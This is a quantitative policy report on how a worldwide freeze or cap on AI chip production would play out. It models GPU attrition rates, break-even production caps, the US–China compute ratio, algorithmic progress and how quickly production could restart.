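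Nvidia replied that old chips are put to new uses and sold to new buyers. SiliconANGLE calls this a value cascade, in which a chip spends its first two years training large models, the next two answering users' requests (inference), and its fifth and sixth on less urgent work such as processing data in batches. SiliconANGLE's analysts still think that faster product cycles will bring the big cloud companies down to five years. Alpine Macro, an investment research firm whose note Ma summarises, argued that software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch, and that a larger number of older chips can often do the inference work of newer ones.

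In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar answered that the cascade works only if there are enough buyers for old chips and new ones do not flood the market. When Tesla cut the price of new cars, used ones lost 25–30% of their value a year, and he expected older chips to lose value in the same way with each new Nvidia generation. H100 rents had already fallen from more than $8 an hour to $2.10 by December 2025. He thought that price covered little more than running costs.

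That last step looks wrong. Electricity accounted for about $0.11 of the $2.10, so other running costs would have had to be nearly $2 an hour, or about $17,000 a year. That is more than half the roughly $30,000 he gives as the price of an H100 (own arithmetic). The claim is plausible only if the running costs include paying for the hardware, which does not affect whether a chip is worth running once someone has bought it.

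He also cited an index that rated Blackwell chips about 25 times as efficient as their predecessors, and concluded that H100s would become uneconomic wherever power was scarce. Nine months later, the B200 earned only about 1.4 times as much per kilowatt as the H100 (own arithmetic). Renters evidently valued the improvement much less than the index implied.

AI chip rents rose during 2026 after an early drop that had seemed to support the pessimists. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter before recovering. By October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, rents had risen 35% since January for the H100 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January.

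Both articles draw on Ornn data published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but the Russian one puts the rise in the H100's rent at 54%. It may instead have reported the gap between the rent and a six-year depreciation path. The 35% figure fits better with the $2.74 renters were paying in mid-October, about 30% more than in December 2025 (own calculation from two indexes that may use different methods). Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and benefits if people believe chips hold their value.

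One good year for rents does not settle the accounting question. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes between what a chip earns in its owner's business, what a buyer would pay for it, and what the same computing capability would cost today. When computing gets cheaper, the replacement cost falls and the books overstate the value of old chips, even those still running. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, disagrees with Burry and says software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal argues that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough.

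For a freeze, however, the accounting matters much less than whether owners keep their chips running. Even if Burry is right about profits, the chips could still run for a decade, because a company has as much reason to use its chips whether or not it overvalued them.

### What a freeze would remove

Nearly every argument for a short useful life depends on new chips arriving. Without them, owners can't upgrade from an H100 to something better, and rivals can't drive down the H100's rental price by installing faster chips. Both pressures would stop once the last new chips reached their owners. Owners could still trade chips with each other, but that would not reduce the total number of chips.

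A freeze would probably also raise rents, giving owners even less reason to switch chips off. Rents rose during a milder shortage in 2026, while chipmakers were still increasing production. 정 attributes a 22% rise in the H100's rent over a single month to companies turning to the older model because they could not get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips. Nebius then raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour starting 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Fast-growing demand also contributed, and its effect cannot be separated from that of limited supply in the price data.

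If chips have a useful life of four to six years, owners retire roughly a sixth to a quarter of a steady stock each year (own arithmetic). That rate would fall in a freeze, because owners could no longer replace the chips they retired. Most chips would stay in service until they failed beyond repair, and losses would be much closer to the 1–5% a year that failures cause.

Owners would still retire some working chips early in a freeze, because they would have a backlog of new chips to install, and those without spare power might remove older ones to make room. A production cap would prolong this, since some better chips would still arrive each year. A low cap would displace few old chips, though, and many of the displaced chips would go to owners with spare power.

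### What could still retire working chips

Nvidia could stop supporting old designs. In 2025, about eight years after releasing the V100, it dropped the chip from version 13 of CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its GPUs. Owners can keep using older versions, although they miss new features and eventually security fixes. In October 2026, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* described the V100 as still suitable for some medium-sized language models, and sellers were charging about $200 extra for the version with more memory.

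During a freeze, Nvidia would have no new AI chips to sell, so it would have a good reason to charge for longer support but far less money to pay its engineers. If its engineers kept improving the software, old chips would do more work. At a loss of 3% a year, one doubling in speed would make up for nearly 23 years of losses (own arithmetic). Developers tend to find the largest gains early in a chip's life, so owners could not count on many doublings.

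Small memory is a more serious handicap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so the model needs at least 13 of them, more than the eight in a standard server. Splitting the model between servers slows it down. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of faster memory, and in September 2026 it rented for 39% more (calculated from Ornn's prices).

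Chips with little memory could therefore lose the best-paid work. But developers choose the size of their models partly to suit the hardware they have. In a freeze that hardware would stop improving, so developers would have good reason to design models that fit it. Smaller models would also still need chips.

A freeze would probably ease power limits. Companies would keep completing power connections and buildings planned for chips they could no longer buy, and each chip that died would free power for another. The buildings should last a long time. Microsoft, for example, now expects to use its data centres for 25 years, up from 15, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*.

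Under a legal limit on the electricity that AI data centres may use, by contrast, owners would keep their most efficient chips running and switch off the rest. A state that broke the agreement could switch the idle chips back on, so retirement reduces the capacity available for breakout only if the chips are scrapped or beyond recovery.

If a freeze led to large numbers of working chips being retired, the most likely cause would be a collapse in demand. Governments that agreed to a freeze might also restrict what people may do with AI, and companies that had borrowed to expand could go bankrupt. Even then, low running costs would limit how many chips were retired. Before 2026, H100 rents fell by about 70% from their peak, and cloud companies kept renting the chips out. A bankrupt company's creditors would either take over its chips, which cost little to run, or sell them cheaply to someone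 who would run them.

### Other equipment that owners could not replace

Cars offer a partial comparison. In 2021 and 2022, a shortage of ordinary computer chips held back car production around the world. American used-car prices in February 2022 were about 40% higher than a year before. The average age of cars on American roads rose from about 12.1 years in 2021 to 12.5 in 2023. Part of that increase came from fewer new cars joining the fleet, but owners also scrapped a smaller share of their cars in 2021 than in 2020.

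That shortage was partial and short, and buyers knew it would end. Cuba had a far longer one. After trade with the United States broke down around 1960, Cuban owners kept American cars from the 1950s on the road for more than 60 years, using home-made parts and engines from other vehicles. Chips would be harder to keep running, because a mechanic can rebuild almost any part of an old car, but few workshops could replace a failed memory stack.

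The closest comparison to a freeze is the Chinese market for AI chips. American export controls have cut Chinese buyers off from regular supplies of Nvidia's A100 since 2022 and of the A800, a version made for China, since 2023, but Chinese demand for both has held up. In September 2026, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* recorded simultaneous price rises for the two chips. One seller was asking 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server when the highest monthly rent for one in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan. A buyer at that price would need 40 months of rent to recover the money, before paying for power (own arithmetic). SMM cautions that a single quote is weak evidence of the market price, but the seller evidently hoped to find a buyer who expected a server built around a 2022 design to earn good money until at least 2030.

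## How fast the stock would shrink

If 1–5% of chips were permanently lost each year, a frozen stock would take 14 to 69 years to halve. If every chip instead left service after four to six years, as the usual figures for useful life suggest, the stock would be gone by the early 2030s. One simple model covers both cases and those in between. All the decline curves and break-even caps below are this report's own calculations, based mainly on Epoch AI's sales estimates.

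### Adding up the batches

The chips sold in one year form a batch, and a smaller share of each batch still works every year. To find the stock at a later date, multiply the size of each batch by the share that survives to its age on that date, then add up the results:

stock t years after the freeze = sum over all batches of (size of batch × share surviving to age a + t)

Here a is the batch's age on the day of the freeze. No new batches arrive after that day, so the result depends only on the sizes of the old batches and the survival curve.

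Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates gives the yearly batches. The 2025 figure below is the total of about 20 million H100e minus the earlier years.

| Year sold | Capacity (million H100e) | Share of the stock at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 6% |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 27% |
| 2025 | 13.1 | 66% |

If a freeze had begun at the end of 2025 and 3% of chips of every age were lost each year, 17.2 million H100e would remain at the end of 2030. If every chip instead retired at exactly five years old, the 2022 and 2023 batches would be gone by the end of 2028, leaving 18.4 million. The 2024 batch would be gone a year later, leaving 13.1 million, and no chips would remain by the end of 2030.

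A freeze would start later than 2025, so the projections need a growth rate for recent sales. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 2.5-fold a year is the better guide because it starts in 2024. Its earlier estimate of 3.3-fold, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, covered sales from 2022 onward and so included the surge of 2023. The newer estimate also fits the 2.6-fold yearly rise in total capacity that Li found, because a stock grows about as fast as sales once sales have grown steadily for several years.

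In a chip stock that has grown 2.5-fold a year, the most recent year's batch makes up 61% of capacity, and the four batches before it make up 24%, 10%, 4% and 2%. The real stock at the end of 2025 was slightly younger.

### The same loss every year

The simplest survival curve assumes that a fixed share r of the surviving chips fails each year:

share surviving to a given age = (1 − r)^age

If the annual failure rate is constant, a new chip and a four-year-old chip are equally likely to fail in the coming year, so the stock's age doesn't affect how fast it shrinks. At 9% a year, the stress case for hot and heavily used chips, 62% of the stock remains after five years. At 3%, the middle of the likely range, 86% remains.

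The half-life is the time the stock takes to fall by half:

half-life = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − r)

It comes to about 7.3 years at 9% and about 23 years at 3%.

### Every chip retires at five years

Accountants' depreciation schedules suggest a very different curve, in which each chip runs perfectly until a fixed age and then leaves service. If that age were exactly five years, a stock that had been growing 2.5-fold a year before the freeze would fall to about 98% of its original size after one year, 95% after two, 85% after three, 61% after four and zero after five.

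The stock would shrink slowly at first because most of the chips are new. In each year of the freeze, it would lose the chips made five years earlier. Those lost in the first year were made when yearly output was about a 39th of its final level, so the loss would be small. Losses would then grow 2.5-fold a year, as output once did, until the largest batch retired in the fifth year. Factories made that batch over a full year, so it would also take a year to retire. Half the stock would be left after about four years and three months, and none after five years.

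If output had been constant for years before the freeze, the stock would shrink much more evenly. Each batch would be a fifth of the total, so the stock would fall to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% before reaching zero.

Epoch AI, whose data go back only to 2022, notes that sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips never wore out. In the 2.5-fold model, those shipments make up 85%.

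A single developer's chips can be even newer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If OpenAI kept all its older chips, it added about 77% of the 2025 total during that year. It probably did keep them, because it reportedly rents most of its computing power under long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

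### Wear-out spread over several years

Real chips would neither fail at a constant rate forever nor all stop on the same day. Engineers often describe the lifetimes of parts with a Weibull curve, which can take either shape or anything between them:

share surviving to a given age = 2^(−(age ÷ median life)^k)

The median life is the age by which half a batch has failed. The exponent k controls how closely failures cluster around that age. At k = 1, the same fraction of the surviving chips fails each year, and at a very high k, almost all chips fail at the same age. This report uses k = 3, which makes the failure rate rise steadily with age. The value is illustrative because nobody has published enough data on old AI chips to estimate it.

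With a median life of five years, 96% of a batch survives for two years, 50% for five and 15% for seven. A median life of ten years roughly represents owners who keep their chips until the hardware wears out. For both curves, the model runs in one-year steps and adds half a year to each batch's age, because factories make chips throughout the year.

The table shows the share of the original stock left after each number of years.

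| Survival assumption | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 10 years | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% lost a year | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 90% | 69 |
| 3% lost a year | 97% | 94% | 91% | 89% | 86% | 74% | 23 |
| 5% lost a year | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 77% | 60% | 14 |
| 9% lost a year | 91% | 83% | 75% | 69% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 |
| Weibull, median life 10 years | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 39% | 8.9 |
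| Weibull, median life 5 years | 95% | 85% | 69% | 50% | 31% | under 1% | 4.0 |
| All retire at 5 years | 98% | 95% | 85% | 61% | 0% | 0% | 4.3 |

The 1%, 3% and 5% rows are the best guide to the first five years of a freeze, because they match the evidence on permanent failures and owners would have little reason to retire working chips. In those rows, roughly 77% to 95% of the stock remains after five years.

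The ten-year forecast is much weaker than the five-year one because it depends on when the chips start to wear out. If 3% of the remaining chips fail each year, 86% of the stock is left after five years and 74% after ten. If the chips have a median life of ten years, 85% is left after five years but only 39% after ten. The parties to a freeze could find out earlier which case applies by collecting failure records every year. The yearly failure rate would stay at 3% in the first case, but in the second it would start below 1% and pass 6% in the fifth year.

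At these rates, the stock would shrink much more slowly than it had grown. It was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and on course for roughly 50 million at the end of 2026. If a freeze began then, attrition at 3% a year would take about 30 years to bring the stock back to 20 million. At 9% it would take almost ten years, and with five-year chip lives about four and a half. Starting the freeze a year earlier would therefore limit the stock more than several years of attrition.

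### Chips already on their way

How long the working stock kept rising after a freeze began would depend on how fast buyers installed the chips they had already bought. Installation can be quick. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, reported a delay of about three months between delivery and earning money, and it had cut this to weeks by late that year. But the gap between sale and use can be longer than the installation time because, as Epoch AI points out, Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, for example when it sells to a server manufacturer.

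Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point. If production had frozen then, the working stock would have grown by 25% to 67% as the remaining chips were installed, before it began to shrink. At a loss of 3% a year, it would then have taken 7 to 17 years to fall back to its level on the day of the freeze. Even at 9% a year, it would have taken two and a half to five and a half years.

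A government that counted only running chips could easily conclude that the freeze had failed. To avoid this, the parties would have to count sold chips from the start, including those in warehouses and on unfinished sites.

Half-built chips in the factories raise a similar problem. If a treaty let plants finish whatever they had started, it might allow about another three months' output. On the projected figures for the end of 2026, that would add about 10 million H100e to a stock of 50 million, an increase of 20%. With attrition of 3% a year, the stock would take six years to shrink back to 50 million.

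### How low a cap would have to be

A cap lets a new batch arrive every year, so the stock no longer falls to zero. If the cap stays the same for long enough, the stock settles at the size where yearly losses equal yearly production:

long-run stock = yearly cap × average life

The break-even cap, which eventually leaves the stock at its present size, is therefore

break-even cap = present stock ÷ average life

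If every chip lasts exactly five years, capping annual production at 20% of the present stock would leave the stock at its present size in the long run. That cap is about a third of the last year's output, which was about 61% of the stock. Any higher cap would eventually let the stock grow.

Holding production at last year's level would roughly triple the stock within four years rather than shrink it. That is still far less growth than four more years at 2.5-fold a year, which would multiply the stock by 39.

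The break-even cap is much lower if chips last longer.

| Survival assumption | Average life (years) | Break-even cap as a share of the stock | As a share of last year's output | For a stock of 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% lost a year | 33 | 3% | 5% | 1.5 million a year |
| 9% lost a year | 11 | 9% | 15% | 4.5 million a year |
| Weibull, median life 10 years | 10 | 10% | 16% | 5 million a year |
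| All retire at 5 years | 5 | 20% | 33% | 10 million a year |

If 3% of the stock were lost each year, a cap of 1.5 million H100e a year would keep it constant. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, so a cap low enough to shrink the stock would in practice be close to a complete freeze.

A cap could also let the stock grow for years before bringing it back down. Suppose that chips do last five years and the parties set the cap at a third of last year's output. That cap equals the average yearly loss, but few chips would wear out at first because most are new. The stock would grow to 118% of its starting size after one year, 135% after two and 145% after three. It would then fall to 141% after four years and return to its starting size in the fifth.

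To keep the stock from ever exceeding its starting size, the parties would have to cap production at 1.6% of the stock in the first year and raise the cap as old batches retired. Each year's cap could equal the output of five years before. This schedule would be hard to negotiate because it would depend on an agreed record of past production and would allow the most new chips in the fifth year, when the stock could otherwise have fallen fastest.

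The parties would have to choose a production cap before they knew how long the chips would last, and a cap set too high would be harder to correct than one set too low. If they assumed a five-year life and allowed production of 20% of the starting stock each year, but only 3% of chips were lost each year, the stock would be 80% larger after five years and would eventually approach nearly seven times its starting size. They could raise a low cap later, but the extra chips from a high cap would stay in service for decades unless somebody removed them. A build-down should therefore start with a cap based on the lowest plausible loss rate.

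### Why a cap must count computing capacity

A cap on the number of chips would be the easiest to measure, but it would be a poor limit because each generation of chips can do much more computing than the one before.

A cap on the number of chips sold could still let the computing capacity sold grow quickly. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips with a combined capacity equivalent to 0.83 million H100s. A year later it sold slightly fewer chips, 1.03 million, with a capacity equivalent to 2.37 million H100s. A cap at its 2024 chip count would have let its capacity sales nearly triple. Across the five largest designers, the number of chips sold rose by 20% over the same year, while the capacity sold rose 2.9-fold.

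Broadcom's TPU shipments followed the same pattern in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of chips shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters, while their total computing capacity doubled because buyers moved to more powerful models. The gap is much larger over longer periods. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100, released in 2016.

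A limit on the number of chips would also give designers a reason to make each one as powerful as possible. For example, they might mount more processor dies in each package and sell the result as one chip.

Limits on money or electricity would have the same weakness. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after adjusting for inflation, but a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. The next table uses Epoch AI's prices and power ratings to show how much money and power one H100e of capacity takes on different Nvidia chips. The power figures exclude cooling and the rest of the server.

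| Nvidia chip | H100e per chip | Power per H100e (watts) | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 1,270 | $38,000 |
| H100 | 1.00 | 700 | $25,000 |
| B200 | 2.53 | 470 | $14,600 |
| B300 | 2.53 | 550 | $17,000 |

With the same power, an owner could get about 2.7 times as much capacity from B200s as from A100s. A limit on power would slow growth in capacity more than a limit on chip numbers would, but would not stop it.

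A cap should therefore limit H100e or a similar measure of total computing capacity. The parties would still have to agree on how fast each chip is, which can be difficult. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that published ratings for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, partly because the chip comes in several versions. Its 8-bit ratings are twice as high, which makes one 910B equal to between 0.28 and 0.40 H100e. A party that used the lowest rating could make 43% more of them under the same cap than one that used the highest. The paper found no published 8-bit rating for the newer 910C and assumed one about twice the 16-bit figure. Inspectors would have to test sample chips, since a manufacturer could otherwise make more chips under the cap by publishing a lower rating.

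Peak speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI notes that H100e conversions are most accurate for training, where the number of operations is usually the limit. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but still counts as one H100e. Under a cap on H100e alone, manufacturers could keep making such improvements without using any of their allowance.

One remedy would be a second limit. In November 2026, Epoch AI released an Inference Performance Index, which Li designed to compare AI hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. A treaty could limit both H100e and a score of this kind, but there would be more rules to negotiate and more properties to inspect. The H100e limit would be more important, since the main fear is usually a forbidden training run.

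### The inputs that matter most

The projections depend most on the loss rate. Raising it from 1% to 5% a year cuts the stock's half-life from 69 years to 14 and makes the break-even cap five times higher. The range of loss estimates is wide because it comes from few replacement records, so better records from large commercial fleets would improve the projections more than anything else.

If owners kept retiring working chips during a freeze, how fast the stock shrank would depend heavily on the age at which they retired them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years for Nvidia's chips. Three years into a freeze, none of the stock would be left if every chip lasted exactly three years, but 94% would be left if every chip lasted six. Longer lifespans seem much more likely in a freeze, because owners would have no new chips to buy.

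The growth rate before the freeze matters less, and it has no effect on the percentages if the stock loses a constant share each year. With every chip retired at exactly five years, the share left after four years would be 52% if sales had doubled each year, 61% at 2.5-fold growth and 70% at 3.3-fold. Slower growth would make the stock older and the decline a little more even, but most of the loss would still come late.

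Errors in the starting stock don't affect the percentages either, but they do change how much capacity is left. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips (the next generation) outside China. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's figures would raise the world total at the time by about 5%, which is less than two years of attrition at 3% a year would remove.

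A defect shared by many chips could change the result more abruptly than any of these. At the end of September 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for about 35% of all the capacity sold since 2022. The operators of the Titan supercomputer replaced 45% of its GPUs because of corroding resistors. If a flaw disabled 45% of Blackwell chips and owners had no replacements, the world would lose about 16% of its capacity, more than it would lose in five years at 3% a year.

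## What the decline does to the gap between the leader and its rivals

If every country stopped making AI chips and lost them at the same rate, the leader's relative advantage would not change. The United States has received about 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 and China about 10%, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. If both countries lost 3% a year, the ratio would still be roughly 7 to 1 after thirty years.

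The absolute gap would shrink. If those shares hold when the world's stock reaches the projected 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, the United States will have 36 million and China 5 million. Losing 3% a year for ten years would leave the United States with 26.5 million and China with 3.7 million, so the gap would fall from 31 million to about 23 million. At 9% a year, it would fall to about 12 million (own arithmetic).

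The ratio of the leader's computing power to its rivals' matters more for competition than the absolute amounts, because it largely determines who can train the bigger model or serve more users. A forbidden training run depends more on the absolute amount, and the decline makes little difference there. Five million H100e working at half their rated speed could perform 10^27 operations in a little over two days. After ten years of losing 3% a year, the same run would take about three days.

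The ratio of 7 to 1 is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese organisations could use about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese AI models need, was nearly the same. Chinese firms rent about 1 million of the 2.8 million in data centres abroad. The American share was 14.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the ratio is about 5 to 1 with the rented chips and 8 to 1 without them (own arithmetic). In a breakout race, 8 to 1 is the better guide, because foreign governments could cut off the rented chips.

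China's share is larger in older data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75% of the performance in its dataset to American machines and 15% to Chinese machines, a ratio of 5 to 1. But the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the American lead has probably grown since, because Nvidia's output has far outpaced China's.

### If the rival's chips are older

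The ratio of the leader's capacity to the rival's stays fixed only if both lose chips at the same rate. If chips retire with age, the side with older chips loses capacity sooner. Suppose every chip retires at five years, and that before the freeze the leader's sales grew 2.5-fold a year while the rival's doubled. The ratio would rise from 7.2 to 7.5 after two years, 7.9 after three and 8.5 after four. In the fifth year, both sides would retire their last and largest batches and have no chips left.

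China's chips are only slightly older than the world's. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese buyers legally obtained nearly 440,000 advanced American chips before the end of 2023, mostly A100s and the versions Nvidia made for China after the first export controls. These chips amount to about 218,000 H100e, or 12% of the capacity inside China, while chips from before 2024 made up about 8% of the stock worldwide. If all these older chips disappeared, the ratio would rise only from 7.2 to about 7.5 (own arithmetic). Most of China's other chips date from 2024 and 2025, so after that the two stocks would age at a similar pace.

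Access to repairs could affect the gap more than the age of the chips. Smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the capacity inside China by ChinaTalk's figures and about a third by Epoch AI's. Their owners cannot count on Nvidia to service them. If China lost 5% of its capacity a year and the United States lost 3%, the ratio of US to Chinese capacity would be about 8 to 1 after five years and 9 to 1 after ten.

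A shared defect could narrow the gap instead, because the United States holds most of the newest Nvidia chips. If a flaw like Titan's disabled 45% of Blackwell chips, and all the disabled chips were American, the ratio would fall from 7.2 to about 5.6. China's mix of Huawei, Nvidia and smaller domestic designs gives it some protection against that kind of failure.

### A freeze on the leader alone

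Suppose now that only the United States, and the countries that make its chips, stop production. Call the whole stock 100 units, so that the leader has 72 and the rival 10. The leader loses 9% of its chips a year. The rival adds 5 units a year and, to keep the sum simple, loses none. The two are level when

72 × 0.91^t = 10 + 5t

After five years the leader has 45 units and the rival has 35. After six years the leader has 41 and the rival has 40, and the rival catches up a few weeks later.

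Most of the assumptions here favour the rival. Parity would take nine years if the leader lost 3% a year, and eight if both sides lost 9%. The rival's assumed output is also higher than China's today. Five units of a 50-million stock is 2.5 million H100e a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing capacity that Chinese firms make, so the national total would be about 1.1 million H100e.

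The next table starts with 36 million H100e for the leader and 5 million for the rival and applies the same loss rate to both (own arithmetic).

| Rival's output | Years to parity, 3% lost a year | Years to parity, 9% lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million H100e a year (China's estimated 2026 output) | 20 | 13 |
| 2 million a year (high forecast for Huawei in 2027) | 13 | 9 |
| 2.5 million a year (the 5 units above) | 10 | 8 |
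| 1 million a year until 2028, 4 million in 2029, 15 million from 2030 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 1 million in 2027, 11 million a year from 2028 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

The second row comes from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. His high case, which he meant to be aggressive, had Huawei making 4 million chips in 2027, each about half as powerful as an H100. That would still give Huawei only about 2% of Nvidia's output that year. Forecasts of Huawei's volumes have run low, though. McGuire's high case for 2025 was 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many.

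The fourth row follows Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 if it relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For 2030, Epoch AI gives an optimistic case of 12 to 18 million, in which Chinese memory makers expand their HBM production 18-fold from the end of 2026. The 4 million for 2029 is an interpolation. In this row, tripling the leader's loss rate brings parity forward by only a few months, because nearly all the catching up comes from the rival's new factories.

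The last row is based on a scenario that Epoch AI calls implausible, in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese firms could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and so makes 11 million H100e. Freezing only the leader's production would make this less implausible. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. If Nvidia had to stop making accelerators while the memory plants stayed open, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would lose their biggest customer, and smugglers would find far more memory for sale. Governments would therefore need to close the HBM lines as well, or enforce the ban on selling to China much more strictly than they do now.

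China's output may also dip before it grows. Epoch AI expects about 430,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to use foreign memory from an old stockpile or from smuggling in 2025, and it expects the stockpile to run out this year. However, Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The company says each generation will roughly double the computing power of the one before, although it still faces production bottlenecks.

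Chips that the leader sells to rivals before a freeze would also narrow the gap. McGuire concluded that if Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, China would receive more computing power than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Adding those chips to the 5 million H100e in the table would cut the initial ratio from 7.2 to 4.5 (own arithmetic).

A rival may be able to match the leader's AI models with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A freeze on chip production is much milder, since American developers would keep working with several times as many chips as their Chinese competitors, but they would lose the growth in chips that keeps them ahead. The years in the table are best read as the time until the rival has the larger fleet, and it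 could have an equally capable model well before then.

### Better algorithms on fewer chips

Attrition reduces the number of chips, while better algorithms let each chip achieve more. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a new model needs to match an older one. Published estimates for language models put the gain at about threefold a year, and some put it higher. Multiplying the two effects gives a rough measure of effective capacity:

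effective capacity after t years = original stock × (1 − r)^t × g^t

If each year 3% of the chips wear out and better algorithms triple the work each chip can do, effective capacity grows 2.9-fold a year. After five years, the surviving 86% of the chips could do work that would have taken about 210 times the original stock at the start. If 9% wear out each year, the figure is about 150 times. At that rate, the gain from algorithms makes up for a year's losses in about a month (own arithmetic).

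Chip losses would outweigh algorithmic progress only if algorithms improved by less than about 3% a year at the lower loss rate, or 10% at the higher one. All reported rates of progress are much faster.

Chips in use today also have room for ordinary software improvements. Epoch AI cites measurements by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, in which the same Nvidia hardware generated 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per GPU with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Switching from the first program to the second would offset more than 50 years of 3% annual losses.

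Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations to become more capable as methods improve. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a run of 10^24 operations five years into the agreement would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 operations today. They therefore want the coalition to restrict research as well as hardware, by prohibiting work that advances frontier AI and checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. A production freeze would not restrict this research.

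The main reply is that algorithmic progress depends on chips. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and the most informative experiments are often large. If computing capacity stops growing, progress should slow.

One of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI progress could accelerate as AI takes over more research, compared the model's normal forecast with one in which computing power for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027. In the normal forecast, AI can take over the coding work of a leading AI company in 2030, and superintelligence arrives 1.3 years later. With the halt, AI can take over that work in 2039, and superintelligence arrives more than five years later.

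The model's designers estimate from interviews and surveys that ten times as much computing power for experiments yields about 2.5 times as much research progress. They think this computing power is roughly tripling each year and the number of human researchers roughly doubling, with both slowing by 2030. On those assumptions, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from computing power. Without growth in computing power, the speed of algorithmic progress would gradually fall to about 30% of what it would have been, and would average about half over the first 12 years.

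The delay depends heavily on when growth stops. When the same forecaster assumed that it stopped at the start of 2029, the coding milestone slipped only to March 2031, about a year later than in the normal forecast, because by 2029 the existing chips would be enough for most of the remaining work. The exercise is informal and depends on uncertain survey answers. It also simplifies the effect of AI doing research itself, which could make human researchers and their computers less of a limit.

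Even if this reply is right, attrition matters little. If algorithms improved at half speed, the gain would be about 1.7-fold a year, and effective capacity would still be about 13 times higher after five years, even with 3% of chips lost each year. At 30% of normal speed, the gain would be about 1.4-fold a year, still far more than the yearly losses. The delay in the model comes from ending growth in computing power. If ten times the computing power yields 2.5 times the research effort, then losing 14% of the chips over five years reduces that effort by only about 6%, and losing 38% reduces it by about 17% (own arithmetic).

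Sceptics argue that algorithms will eventually let one machine do what now takes a data centre, so a hardware freeze can only delay dangerous AI. Defenders answer that discovering such a method is much harder than using it. A team with a large cluster might find it, and others could then repeat it with little compute. If so, a freeze delays dangerous AI longest when it starts before anyone has a cluster big enough to make the discovery.

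### Restarting production

If the stock of chips had been growing 2.5-fold a year, one more year of output at the old rate would equal about 61% of the chips that existed when the freeze began. After five years of 3% annual losses, factories running at that rate would need less than three months to replace the worn-out chips. After five years of 9% losses, they would need about seven and a half months. Even at the higher loss rate, a party that kept its plants and staff could undo five years of attrition in little more than a year, including the time it takes to make a new chip.

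New chips would take months to arrive after a freeze ended. An advanced processor wafer goes through many hundreds of steps over roughly three to four months. Packaging and testing take several more weeks, and memory makers have to build and stack the HBM before packaging can begin. In its model of Huawei's output, Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip. If the plants were ready on the day the freeze ended, new accelerators would start to appear about five months later. With 3% yearly losses during the freeze, the stock would be back at its old level about eight months after the restart.

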